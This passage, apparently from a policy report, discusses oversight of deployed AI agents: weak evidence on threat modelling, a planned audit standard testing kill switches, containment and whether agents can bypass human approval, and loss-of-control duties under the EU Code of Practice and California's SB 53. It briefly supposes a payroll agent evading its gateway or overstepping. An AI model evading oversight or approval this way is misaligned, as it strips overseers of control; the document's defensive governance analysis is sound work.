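Nobody seems to know how often teams apply a threat model to the agents they deploy. Leath and Huang say that thousands of agents are in live use without any threat model, but they give no data for the figure. They had scanned dozens of codebases, which is enough to identify common faults but not to estimate how widespread they are. The companies whose code they examined may also be unusual, because they were more careful than most or already suspected a problem.

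Official guidance has been published, but that doesn't show that anyone follows it. A useful survey would ask for evidence, such as the date a company last practised stopping its agent and the name of the person who accepted the residual risk. A survey that asked only whether a company "has a threat model" would also count companies where nobody has opened the document since the agent went live.

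### Checks by outsiders

An outside auditor could test the payroll company's claims about its controls. The CSAI Foundation, a non-profit launched by the Cloud Security Alliance, is preparing a standard for such audits, the Catastrophic Risk Annex. The annex will extend the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, a list of safeguards, to risks such as loss of human oversight and uncontrolled system behaviour.

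The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026), the plan it published in April, sets out four phases:

| Period | Planned work |
|---|---|
| June to September 2026 | Write the controls, a catalogue of high-risk scenarios and the evidence that auditors will require |
| October to December 2026 | Develop tests of resistance to manipulation, limits on tools, rollback and containment |
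| January to June 2027 | Run pilot audits at AI developers, cloud providers and other companies, and train assessors |
| July to December 2027 | Publish results in a public registry, compare organisations and report on the state of their controls |

The planned evidence includes logs from running systems, results of simulated attacks, and incident drills. Auditors would check, for example, that an agent can't bypass human approval and that a kill switch works under pressure. These records and tests are much better evidence than a written policy. The payroll company could prepare by keeping the results of its quarterly exercises, including the ones that went badly.

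According to the CSAI Foundation's project page, *Catastrophic Risk Annex*, work began in June 2026 and should finish in December 2027. Coefficient Giving is funding the project. The page describes a group of experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and national security as already working on the controls, but the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) still described the controls and pilot audits as future work when it formally announced the project on 5 August. No finished controls or audit results appear to be public yet.

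It is too early to say whether the audits will be any good. The April plan lists autonomy limits, tool governance and containment as families of controls, which suit cases where an agent is hijacked or oversteps. None obviously covers an administrator who misuses an obedient agent, although the catalogue of scenarios could still include that case. The pilots also depend on organisations that volunteer, and those with the worst controls have the least reason to do so.

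### Who has a legal duty to prevent loss of control?

The loss-of-control duties in the EU Code of Practice and California's Senate Bill 53 apply to companies that develop AI models. The payroll company only uses one, so neither set of duties applies to it.

Stix and colleagues write that the EU Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which the companies it covers must assess and mitigate. They call these companies both "developers" and "deployers", but "developers" is the better word because the Code is for providers of general-purpose AI models. The Code is voluntary, so its specific commitments bind only those who sign it.

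The duty is narrower than the Code's definition of loss of control might suggest. Stix and colleagues point out that a systemic risk must have a "significant impact on the Union market" and be able to spread widely through the companies that depend on a model. They conclude that the Code probably wasn't meant to cover small failures such as a single deleted database. By that reading, a few lost pay calculations wouldn't count either, but a fault that made the same model damage thousands of companies' systems might.

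California's law includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, should identify, respond to and report. But the first signs may appear at a customer. If the payroll agent starts evading its gateway, the company will have the logs, although the duty to report falls on the model's developer. The company should agree in its contract to tell the developer about such behaviour, and ask the developer to pass on warnings from other customers.
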